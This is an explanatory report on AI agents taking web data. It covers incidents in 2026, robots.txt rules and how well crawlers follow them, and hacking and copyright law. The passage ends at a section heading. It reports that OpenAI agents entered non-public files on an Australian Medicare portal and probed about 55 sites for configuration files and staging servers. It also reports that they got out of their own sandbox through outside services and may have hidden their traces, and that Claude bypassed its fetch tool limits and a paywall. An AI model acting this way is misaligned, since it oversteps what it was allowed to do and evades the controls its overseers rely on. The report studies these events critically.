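In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. One source it tried was the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files there.

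The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had tried different techniques to get information and had ended up with unauthorised access. A flaw in the portal's public reporting interface had let it read files that the site was not supposed to give to visitors. The public files were at degree 1 and the non-public files at degree 5. The non-public files are a borderline case for this report because the agency had not configured its server to give them to everyone.

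Degree 5 and degree 2 can be hard to tell apart when the weakness is in an interface. The logistics platform's interfaces were at degree 2 because they made no checks. Albanese's description of an agent trying one technique after another suggests degree 5, although a detailed technical account could change that classification.

The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or reached the wider network of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, though investigations were still under way when Albanese spoke on 24 September. Some reports made the incident sound worse. For example, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) calls it a hack of the Medicare health programme, with which nearly everyone in the country shares data. The portal held statistics that the government considered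 non-sensitive. Patients' records would be much more serious, but the early release of the OBR's forecast, which also contained no personal data, led to a resignation. Albanese did not say what the non-public files contained.

OpenAI disputed little of this. It confirmed the incident, said it had learned of it in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity", and apologised to the Australian government in late September. Albanese called the situation unacceptable, and much of his criticism was about how long OpenAI took to tell his government and how it did so. (The duties to notify come in a later section.)

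The task was about as harmless as the one in Georgia. In both cases, someone wanted public statistics and the agent had trouble getting them the ordinary way. As far as the published accounts show, nobody told either agent to get past a barrier. A company therefore can't rely on harmless instructions to keep an agent at degrees 1 and 2, because the agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task.

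### Asymmetric Security's 55 websites

The broadest claims came from Asymmetric Security, a start-up that investigates computer intrusions. On 1 October it published a report on activity between March and 20 September 2026 that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. According to Smalley, Asymmetric found that the agents had accessed data from 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the sites of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

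The agents seemed to be researching public health data. Asymmetric found searches for prescription statistics from an Australian government institute and trade figures from a United Nations body. It said most of the data the agents collected was public.

The agents' methods were less ordinary. The records showed agents trying to find exposed configuration files, creating accounts, and sending requests through other companies' services. Asymmetric also said that agents had accessed staging environments, the test copies of websites where developers try out changes before making them live.

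These activities belong at different degrees. Reading public statistics on an open page is at degree 1, and creating an account that anyone may create is at degree 4. A staging environment could be at degree 2 if its owner left it unlinked, or at degree 5 if the agents got past a login, and Smalley's article doesn't specify which. Configuration files are perhaps the clearest example of data that nobody means to publish, since they often contain passwords and keys. A server that gives such a file to any visitor exposes it at degree 2 even before an agent requests it. However, the reported evidence is of attempts to find these files, and it doesn't establish that the agents obtained any.

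Some of the barriers were limits that AI companies had placed on their own agents. OpenAI ran its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and Asymmetric said they used outside services to "gain full web access despite the constraints of their sandbox". Claude also got around the limits of its own fetch tool. The five degrees measure only barriers set by the data holder, so an agent that breaks its own company's rules to read an open web page has still taken data at degree 1, and the page's owner may have no complaint. But the company has learned that its controls can be bypassed, which makes it harder to argue later that it could not have foreseen a worse case.

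The report warrants caution. Asymmetric had started investigating only days earlier, after news of the Australian case, and relied entirely on publicly available records, without OpenAI's logs or, apparently, those of the 55 websites. Smalley notes that Asymmetric gave no further detail on how it reached its conclusions and that no outside experts had confirmed them. Without the right logs, Asymmetric's count could be far off, as the OBR inquiry's was.

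Asymmetric also thought that the agents had erased traces of their activity, so public records could not show whether they had reached sensitive data. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said they may have been deliberately hiding their activity. A simpler explanation is that they were using whatever services gave them web access, and that throwaway accounts leave few records whatever their purpose. OpenAI could probably tell from its own logs whether the agents meant to hide their activity, if it kept their step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating, and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks" using publicly available information.

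OpenAI's reply is compatible with nearly everything Asymmetric reported. Both said that much or most of the data was public. OpenAI described the tasks and the information, while Asymmetric was mainly concerned with how the agents got it.

### What "publicly available" covered

All these cases involve the same confusion between whether data is publicly available and how strong a barrier stood in front of it. An agent may take a public statistic from a test server that was never meant for visitors. The reverse happened at 302.ai, where private chat logs were openly accessible.

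People also used the words for different kinds of availability. Georgia's officials meant that anyone could have the data for free, while Anthropic's spokesperson said that anyone could derive it from something the state sells. OpenAI gave more information than either in its statement about the SEC, because it also said what its agents had not used or reached.

| Case | Who called the data public | Degree of barrier | What remains unclear |
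|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | The state; Anthropic called the underlying data available to anyone for a fee | Probably 4 | Whether every visitor could get a token, and what the fee was for |
| SEC and Census Bureau | OpenAI | 1 or 2 | What was unexpected about the access |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government, for some of the files | 1 for the public files, 5 for the others | What the non-public files contained |
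| 55 websites | Asymmetric for most of the data, OpenAI for much of the activity | Mostly 1 or 2, with some at 4 and perhaps 5 | Whether the staging environments had a login, and what the agents took from them |

A firm that says only that its agent took public data therefore leaves out the facts that matter most for its own responsibility. Its disclosure would be more useful if it also stated whether the agent needed a token, account or password, whether the site's owner had asked automated visitors to stay away, and whether the server behaved as the owner intended. The firm could do this without naming the website or explaining how to repeat what the agent did. Anthropic's October report provides some of this information by grouping cases according to what Claude did.

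A data holder's claim that its data was public isn't enough proof either, because the holder may want to avoid the embarrassment of admitting an exposure. Georgia cited the free Data Hub as its reason for calling the data public, and outsiders can check that reason.

### What the firms changed

Anthropic made the most definite change. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. Testers can instead give a model only saved copies of web pages, which makes a test less realistic but prevents the model from submitting a form to a real agency or querying a real dashboard.

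This change might not have prevented the Georgia case. The researcher was using Claude for a statistics project, which sounds more like everyday internal use than an evaluation. Projects that need current data from a website require access to the live web, so Anthropic has to depend on other measures for them. Kanchwala writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that the company has added safeguards to block similar actions.

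Those safeguards have to distinguish tokens that a server gives to everyone from tokens that the owner meant for customers. Blocking every token request would make an agent much less useful, because requesting a token is a normal part of using many websites. The distinction is difficult to make, and in Georgia the company and the state could not agree even afterwards on which kind of token was involved.

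OpenAI's announced changes were mostly about finding and reporting misbehaviour. The company introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, and began notifying organisations whose systems its agents might have affected. It said a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident, since it may only point out a weakness the organisation would want to fix. Such notices could help data holders who don't know their data is exposed.

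A review after the event can't stop an agent, though. OpenAI found the Medicare access about two months after it happened. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if such a well-resourced lab could not see its agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either. Sharma recommended dedicated monitoring of agents while they run. Security companies such as Manifold often recommend more monitoring, but the two-month delay supports Sharma's point.

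Cutting off an agent's web access also works only if the agent can't get around the block. If Asymmetric is right, OpenAI's agents had restricted access and found a way around the restrictions.

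## What do robots.txt and similar signals ask of crawlers, and do they bind anyone?

The sandbox that OpenAI's agents apparently got around was a limit OpenAI had set for its own software. Data holders can't change such limits, but they can post instructions for automated visitors on their own servers, usually in a robots.txt file. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed a website Koster ran. Search engines adopted the idea, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard. The file was meant to spare servers unwanted traffic, not to keep information secret.

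### How a crawler reads the file

Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, describe the procedure. A crawler first requests the file at a fixed address, which is the top level of the site followed by "/robots.txt". The file contains groups of rules. Each group starts with the names of the crawlers it applies to, and the lines below give paths (the part of an address after the site's name) that those crawlers may or may not fetch. An organisation might publish these five lines:

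```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/press/
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Suppose a crawler called ExampleBot has found a link to /drafts/budget.pdf. No group names ExampleBot, so it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to every crawler without its own group. It then compares the path with each rule, starting from the first character. Only "/drafts/" matches, so ExampleBot should not fetch the file. Both rules match /drafts/press/notice.html, but ExampleBot may fetch that page because the longer match takes precedence, and "/drafts/press/" has 14 characters while "/drafts/" has 8. ExampleBot may also fetch /contact.html, because a crawler may fetch anything that no rule matches.

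GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has its own group here. A lone slash matches every path, so GPTBot should fetch nothing but robots.txt itself. Site owners may not realize that GPTBot ignores the first group completely. If the owner changed the last line to "Disallow: /images/", GPTBot could fetch everything in the drafts folder, because the rule about drafts is in the first group.

The standard also covers what happens when a crawler can't get the file. If the server replies with a code in the 400s, such as 403 or 404, the crawler may fetch anything on the site, so a holder that refuses all requests for its robots.txt file places no restrictions on crawlers. If the server breaks down and replies with a code in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers may also reuse a stored copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a new rule may not take effect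 for a day.

Koster and colleagues write that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization." In their security notes, they tell site owners to use a real control, such as a login, for anything that needs one. A robots.txt rule is at most evidence of what the owner wanted, so data covered only by such a rule is at degree 3.

### Noindex comes too late for exposed data

A noindex instruction has no effect on a page that robots.txt stops the crawler from fetching, as Claude's shared chats showed. Even when noindex works, it does little to protect data that the holder never meant to release. The crawler has already received the whole page by the time it reads the instruction, which covers only listing the page in search results, not storing a copy or training a model on it.

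A holder that finds an exposed page should take it down or put it behind a login, but should probably not also block it in robots.txt. Search engines have to request the address again to find out that the page is gone, and they may keep listing it if a block stops them.

### The holder has to know about the exposure

A data holder can only flag a file it knows crawlers could reach. The OBR's staff believed WordPress was holding back their forecast, so they had no reason to write a rule about it. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence of what a holder wanted, because the holders with the worst exposures are often the least likely to have written one. A firm that finds no rule against collecting a file can fairly say that it broke none, but it can't infer that the holder agreed to the copying.

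A holder that does know about a sensitive folder can list it in robots.txt, but anyone can read that file, including people looking for something to steal. Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path makes it public. If a company adds the line "Disallow: /payroll-2026/", strangers no longer have to guess the folder's address. The line moves the folder from degree 2 to degree 3 for crawlers that follow the rules, but closer to degree 1 for everyone else.

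Site owners can avoid both problems by disallowing everything except the folders they mean to publish. This reveals no secret addresses and covers files that nobody knows are there. On a test server or storage bucket that should never appear in search results, "Disallow: /" on its own has almost no downside. On a company's main website, this approach is riskier because a new section will be missing from search engines until someone remembers to allow it. In either case, the rules only work on crawlers whose operators choose to comply.

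### What the AI firms say their programs will do

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot to collect them for ChatGPT's search feature, and a site can block either one without the other. In guidance for advertisers, OpenAI writes that its crawlers respect robots.txt and stop crawling immediately where it forbids them to, although according to its main documentation, search results can take about a day to adjust.

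ChatGPT-User is the program that visits a page when someone's question to ChatGPT calls for it. OpenAI says that because a user starts the visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". PPC Land reported that earlier documentation had included ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt, and a later PPC Land article dates the change to December 2025.

| Firm | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
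|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot follows robots.txt | OAI-SearchBot follows it | ChatGPT-User may not |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot follows it | Claude-SearchBot follows it | Claude-User follows it |
| Google | Sites can refuse by blocking the name "Google-Extended" | Googlebot follows it | Generally ignores it |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The entries for Anthropic and xAI rely on *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), which compared the companies' documentation before testing their fetchers. According to the paper, Anthropic makes no exception for visits that a user starts. Google's exception matters for agents because Google counts Google-Agent among its user-triggered fetchers. Perplexity and Meta have claimed similar exceptions for their fetchers.

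A fetcher that opens pages at one person's request, then stores them and reuses them for other people, is acting partly as a crawler for a small search index, which is what robots.txt was written for. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one account to answer questions from another. This reuse weakens the case for exempting these fetchers from robots.txt, which is that people don't read the file before opening a page and a fetcher is doing what the person would otherwise have done in a browser.

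Most sites don't use these controls. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that about 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for named AI crawlers in September 2026. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports a higher rate: 41.3% of the sites IPTC crawled ban CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. That ban affects every developer that trains on Common Crawl's archive.

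### How well crawlers comply

The most detailed evidence comes from a Duke University study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which tested how automated visitors, or bots, respond to different rules on one busy university website. The researchers put up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each in early 2025. The first was the site's normal file, which barely restricted anyone. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. The third allowed most bots into only one folder, and the fourth banned them from the whole site. At the university's request, the researchers exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines, from the last two versions.

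The researchers then calculated the share of each bot's behaviour that followed the rule in force. Under the total ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

| Program | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
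| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all categories of bot, average compliance fell from 62% for the waiting time to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The waiting-time figure may exaggerate this trend, because a slow bot can comply without reading the file, and the researchers counted any visitor that made only one request as fully compliant. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers went against the trend, since they always obeyed the total ban but obeyed the waiting time only about half to two-thirds of the time.

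As the middle column shows, about 70% of GPTBot's requests went to parts of the site that robots.txt had disallowed, and the study doesn't explain why. That is worrying for a holder that wants to keep crawlers out of particular folders. The result suggests that a total ban is safer than a partial one, though it comes from a single site.

The results were more reassuring on three of the university's other websites. Their robots.txt files blocked only an error page and a folder called "secure", and every bot stayed out of both. But anyone could learn from the files that the folder existed. Kim and colleagues don't say what was in it or whether it had a password.

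In the tests of the single folder and the total ban, 15 of 47 bots didn't request robots.txt. In the wider data, which covered 36 websites over 40 days, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. A holder that discovers an exposure and adds a rule could therefore wait much longer than the standard's 24 hours for it to have any effect.

Kim and colleagues also cite a smaller study of seven AI bots. The six whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt all did so, while the seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise and ignored the file. In the Duke results, promises matched behavior less closely. Applebot and several others performed badly despite promises to comply, while PerplexityBot, which the researchers list as having made no promise, did better on the single-folder rule than GPTBot.

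### The change in ChatGPT-User

Chen and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, tested user-triggered fetchers between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, put unguessable codes in the pages and asked AI services questions that could be answered only by reading a page. They then used the server logs to see what each service had requested.

Claude-User behaved much as Anthropic had promised. It requested robots.txt no more than a second before requesting its first page. For 99.9% of its page requests, it had checked the file within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and neither did any visitor the researchers could trace to xAI.

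The abstract states that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt", which is slightly more than the test showed. Both websites let every crawler visit every page, so neither company's fetcher broke a rule. But a program that never reads the file can't follow a ban in it unless it gets the rules another way, such as from a copy stored by another of the company's crawlers.

In the Duke study, every request that ChatGPT-User made under the total ban in early 2025 was for robots.txt, so it was reading the file and complying. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025, and by the following autumn the fetcher had apparently stopped checking the file. If a data holder's robots.txt file kept ChatGPT out in a 2025 test, the same file would no longer have done so a year later.

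Chen and colleagues also tested Cache-Control, a header that site operators can use to say how long others may reuse a copy of a page, or to ask them not to store one. The services largely ignored it. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes at OpenAI and for a day or more at Anthropic and xAI. In mid-October, Anthropic began to respect "no-store", one of the stricter instructions, on the researchers' sites, but not consistently elsewhere. If those delays also apply when a page disappears, a chatbot could keep repeating a leaked document for a day after the holder removes it.

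### Crawlers that are not what they seem

Robots.txt rules identify crawlers by name, but a program can send any name. In August 2026 the security company GreyNoise reported that somebody was using the names of AI crawlers while searching for leaked credentials. Between 28 July and 23 August, the same 824 network addresses sent requests under six names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, with nearly equal numbers for each name. None of the addresses was on the lists the four companies publish for their real crawlers.

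The impostors mostly requested files such as ".env", in which applications store database passwords and cloud keys. They never requested robots.txt under any of the six names. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other path and never requested a credential file. One of the forged names, "Google-Extended", was recognizable as fake because it exists only for site owners to write in robots.txt, and no Google crawler identifies itself that way. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under that name.

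GreyNoise saw only the requests and doesn't know whether any server returned a file. The attackers didn't need robots.txt to know where to look, since they were trying standard file names that many applications share. Leaving a sensitive path out of robots.txt is sensible, but it won't protect a file with a predictable name.

A log entry with "ClaudeBot" in it doesn't prove that Anthropic took anything. Kim and colleagues found signs that 18 bots were impersonated, though this was usually rare. For example, only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name came from suspicious networks. Before blaming an AI company, a data holder should check the visitor's IP address against the company's published list.

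A holder can also make the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, sends a median of six requests per question and uses addresses from over a thousand networks. A holder reading its logs would probably mistake these requests for visits by several people.

GreyNoise advised companies to raise an alarm whenever anyone requests an ".env" file, because no crawler has a reason to request one. A few weeks later, Asymmetric Security reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had also looked for exposed configuration files. The advice is still good, but such a request may now come from an AI company.

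Cryptographic signatures would make these disputes easier to settle. The company that runs a bot signs each request with a secret key, and servers check the signature with a matching key that the company has published. An impostor who copies the bot's name still can't produce a valid signature. Cloudflare already has such a system, called Web Bot Auth. IETF participants are working on a common method, which Chen and colleagues still described as emerging in November 2026.

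A signature would identify the visitor but would not show whether it had permission. It also would not help when a company prefers not to identify its agent. That choice was central to a retailer's lawsuit over a shopping agent, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), and a US appeals court lifted an order against the agent in August.

### A shared signal for AI training

Robots.txt is about collecting pages, but many site owners mainly object to what companies do with the pages afterwards. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is addressing this. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* explains that site owners would use robots.txt to say how crawlers may collect their content and the group's proposed preferences to say how companies may use it.

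The group's work is unfinished. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) proposes terms for the different uses, but the April draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus in the group. In August, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposed stating preferences in two places, a new line in robots.txt and a header called Content-Usage that a server sends with each file.

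On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a simpler signal in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site would add an ordinary robots.txt group for an imaginary crawler called "__usage_ai-training", and any path that the group disallows would be off limits for training. Kessler (2026) reports in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour the signal, and that an Anthropic engineer told an IETF mailing list that the company had begun building support for it.

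The three companies had promised to honour the signal, but none was doing so on 1 November, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI expects to start in the coming months, and Search Engine World advises site owners to keep blocking GPTBot until then. The IETF has not endorsed the proposal. The companies would also differ in how they apply it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will extend it to "grounding", in which its Gemini chatbot draws on web pages as it answers. Microsoft will stop accepting its older opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on it will have to switch.

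Under Kelley's proposal, a group marked with an asterisk doesn't count as a training preference. A holder that has used one to ban all crawlers from its test server would also need to add the new group to object to training on copies that somebody had made anyway.

The signal would do little to protect exposed records even if every company honoured it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that a crawler can still fetch the page. The company would therefore have a copy of the customer list even if it kept its promise not to train on it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, adds that site owners would still rely on the companies to keep their word.

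### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

The publisher Ziff Davis tried to make robots.txt binding through US copyright law. It had used the file to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay out of its websites, and it accused OpenAI of copying its articles anyway. One of its claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Broadly, a measure does this if a visitor normally has to supply information, such as a password, or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

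Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He wrote that robots.txt no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access*, 2025). He also wrote that a crawler can reach the page without doing anything except "impertinently disregarding the request" (reproduced on Barry Sookman's blog, 2025).

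Stein also reasoned that even if robots.txt did control access, OpenAI had not circumvented it, because circumvention requires a positive act and ignoring an instruction isn't one. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) gives both reasons in its summary of the case.

In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis add further allegations about industry practice, OpenAI's own understanding of robots.txt and changes to GPTBot. Site owners often argue that robots.txt has force because the whole industry has treated it as a rule for 30 years. The refusal suggests that this argument won't turn a request into an access control under the DMCA.

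The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It comes from a trial court, so other courts can disagree, and Stein let other claims continue, including one for contributory copyright infringement. It also leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could matter under contract or hacking law, which apply different tests.

A case about a stronger barrier had a different result. Reddit sued SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results, for getting past SearchGuard, a system designed to block bots while letting people through. Loeb & Loeb report that the court found it plausible, at an early stage of the case, that SearchGuard effectively controls access. The court rejected the defendants' argument that a measure can't control access if any human can see the same content. US copyright law may therefore protect a page that anyone can view, provided that the server uses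 some measure to block bots and not just a robots.txt file.

### The European opt-out

European law gives a written objection more force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and is generally taken to include AI training. The exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved their rights in an appropriate way, which for material on the public web means in a machine-readable form. A company that copies a work despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless it has a licence or another exception applies.

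The directive doesn't name robots.txt, and there is no agreed method. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers. Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, found 275 websites whose robots.txt files cite the directive by number, mostly in a few lines of legal text above the rules. A crawler that follows RFC 9309 would skip those lines as comments, so only the rules below them would affect what it crawls.

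The EU's AI Act builds on this opt-out by requiring companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these reservations. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies, and to not bypassing technical barriers such as paywalls.

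Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The commitment is about crawlers that gather material for data mining and training, so it probably doesn't cover ChatGPT-User. OpenAI could then keep its exception for user-initiated visits and still comply with the code.

A holder of exposed records could rarely enforce these rules itself, because the rules protect the owners of copyright and related rights. Copyright covers original expression, and a list of customers' addresses or a file of passwords has hardly any. EU law also gives some protection to databases that took a substantial investment to compile, which might help a few holders. In a leak like the one at 302.ai, any copyright in the chat messages would mostly belong to the people who typed them.

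Holders benefit indirectly when a crawler follows robots.txt for copyright reasons, because the crawler doesn't check whether each file contains anything copyrightable before it obeys. If the storage server had "Disallow: /" in place from the start, the crawler would not collect the customer list or anything else on the server. If it took the list anyway, the data subjects' complaint would fall under privacy law, where regulators can count a firm's disregard for these signals against it.

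## Is fetching unprotected data unauthorised access under hacking law?

A data holder that considers the copying of its files a break-in would turn to hacking law, which in the United States is mostly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The information doesn't have to be secret, and the Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

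In the CFAA, Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". It never defined "authorization", so courts have to decide whether the word means the owner's permission or the access the server granted. Using a crawler to copy an open payroll file may break the law under the first reading, but not under the second.

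### Gates up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a database of licence-plate records. In return for about $5,000, he looked up a plate for an acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI. The search broke police rules, and prosecutors argued that using a database for a forbidden purpose exceeds authorised access. A jury convicted him, but in 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

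The Court's test in Van Buren v. United States is a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and once inside either can or cannot enter a particular area of it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives restricted files, folders and databases as examples. Van Buren was allowed to open the licence-plate records, so his reason for opening them didn't matter. The majority feared that the prosecutors' reading would criminalise reading the news on a work computer against an employer's rules.

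This test seems to favour whoever fetches exposed data, since the gate on the holder's server was up. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. If a written rule can lower a gate, a notice on a website might make a successful request unauthorised. Another footnote in the opinion gives some support to counting only technical limits, because it connects authorisation with authentication, which checks whether a user's credentials allow them past the gate.

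### Public profiles on LinkedIn

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which staff might be about to leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt file banned most bots, and the company also ran systems to detect and block them. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and warned that further copying would break the CFAA. hiQ sued for an order letting it continue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019, and again in April 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of Van Buren.

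The judges reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only on a computer that normally requires permission, for example through a password. Anyone with a browser could open these profiles, so there was no permission for LinkedIn's letter to revoke. The same court had ruled for Facebook in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), where the data, unlike LinkedIn's public profiles, was behind a login. A company had entered Facebook accounts using logins that the users had shared with it. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that carrying on after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised.

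hiQ was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied, though lawyers often cite the case as a firm holding. LinkedIn's members had also chosen to make their profiles public, whereas nobody chose to publish the chat logs at 302.ai. The court's reasoning still seems to cover those logs, because it depends on whether the server required permission, not on whether the owner would have wanted it to. A judge considering leaked medical files might nevertheless try to distinguish the case.

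LinkedIn eventually won under contract law. Ropes & Gray report that in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping data and using fake profiles. A month later the case ended in a consent judgment, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Contract law is less useful to someone who exposed data by mistake, because a storage bucket or forgotten test server rarely has terms of use, and a crawler's operator has probably not agreed to any.

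### AT&T's list of iPad owners

The closest precedent for an unintended exposure is United States v. Auernheimer, which began in 2010. AT&T provided mobile internet for iPads and wanted to save its customers from typing their email address at every login. When an iPad opened AT&T's login page, the web address it requested included the serial number of its SIM card. The server looked up that number and returned the page with the customer's email address filled in. The server did not check that the request came from the customer's iPad.

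Daniel Spitler noticed that changing the serial number brought up a different customer's email address. The numbers were about 20 digits long but followed a pattern, so guessing them was practical. Spitler wrote a program, the "account slurper", that tried one number after another and labelled its requests as coming from an iPad. Andrew Auernheimer, known online as "weev", helped improve it. Within a few days they had collected about 114,000 email addresses. Auernheimer told journalists about the flaw, and the news site Gawker published the story with some redacted addresses.

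Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged both men, and Spitler pleaded guilty. The prosecutors argued that AT&T had meant each email address only for the customer it belonged to, and that the two men had got the addresses by posing as those customers' iPads. The defence replied that AT&T had set no password and that its server gave the addresses to anyone who requested them. In November 2012 a jury convicted Auernheimer of identity fraud and of conspiring to violate the CFAA. The judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

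In April 2014 the Third Circuit overturned Auernheimer's conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, and it did not decide whether the access was unauthorised. Neither man had been in New Jersey at the time, and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. Auernheimer left prison after about a year, and prosecutors did not try him again.

The judges did comment on access in a footnote about New Jersey's own computer crime law. They noted that no evidence at trial showed that the program got past a password or other code-based barrier, and they said AT&T had "unintentionally published" the email addresses. The comment describes degree 2 well, where the server leaves an unlinked address unprotected, but it is not binding and does not interpret the CFAA.

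The Auernheimer decision offers an AI firm only limited comfort, because prosecutors and a jury treated the conduct in that case as a serious crime. Van Buren would give a defendant a better argument today. The facts are closer to what an agent might do than to ordinary crawling. An agent that changes a number in a web address to see what comes back is doing what Spitler did, on a smaller scale.

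### Should a login mark the line?

Orin Kerr, a law professor who had argued Auernheimer's appeal, proposed a general answer in "Norms of Computer Trespass" (2016). Kerr starts from physical trespass, where the law relies on shared expectations about the kind of place and the means of entry. People may walk into an open shop without asking, but they may not climb in through its chimney or walk into a stranger's unlocked house.

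Kerr likens the web to the shop because people run web servers so that strangers can request pages from them. He argues that opening a page is authorised unless the owner requires authentication. Stealing or guessing a password is trespass, and so is exploiting a flaw to make the server do something it was never meant to do. Terms of use, IP address blocks and CAPTCHAs may slow visitors down, but in Kerr's view getting around them is not a crime. A web address that the owner thought nobody would find does not restrict access either, so Kerr would have acquitted Auernheimer of unauthorised access.

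This rule's main attraction is that visitors can tell when they are about to break the law. It also places responsibility for preventing unwanted access on the data holder, who can usually add a password easily.

The best reply is that a misconfigured server is weak evidence of what its owner agreed to. James Grimmelmann, another law professor, argued in "Consenting to Computer Use" (2016) that authorisation depends on the owner's consent. What the software allows is some evidence of consent, but so are the owner's words, and software can allow things by mistake. Kerr accepts part of this, since he counts exploiting a flaw as trespass even though the server carries out the attacker's command. If a programming error that gives out private files isn't consent, it is hard to see why a wrong setting in a storage bucket would be.

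Kerr can answer that opening a web address is an ordinary way to use the web and SQL injection is not. That distinction seems right for criminal law, where people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. It is less convincing in a civil case against a company that knew the files were private and kept copying them. Kerr's rule is also hard to apply to share links, because a long random address works much like a password, but the server doesn't check who the visitor is.

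### Amazon v. Perplexity

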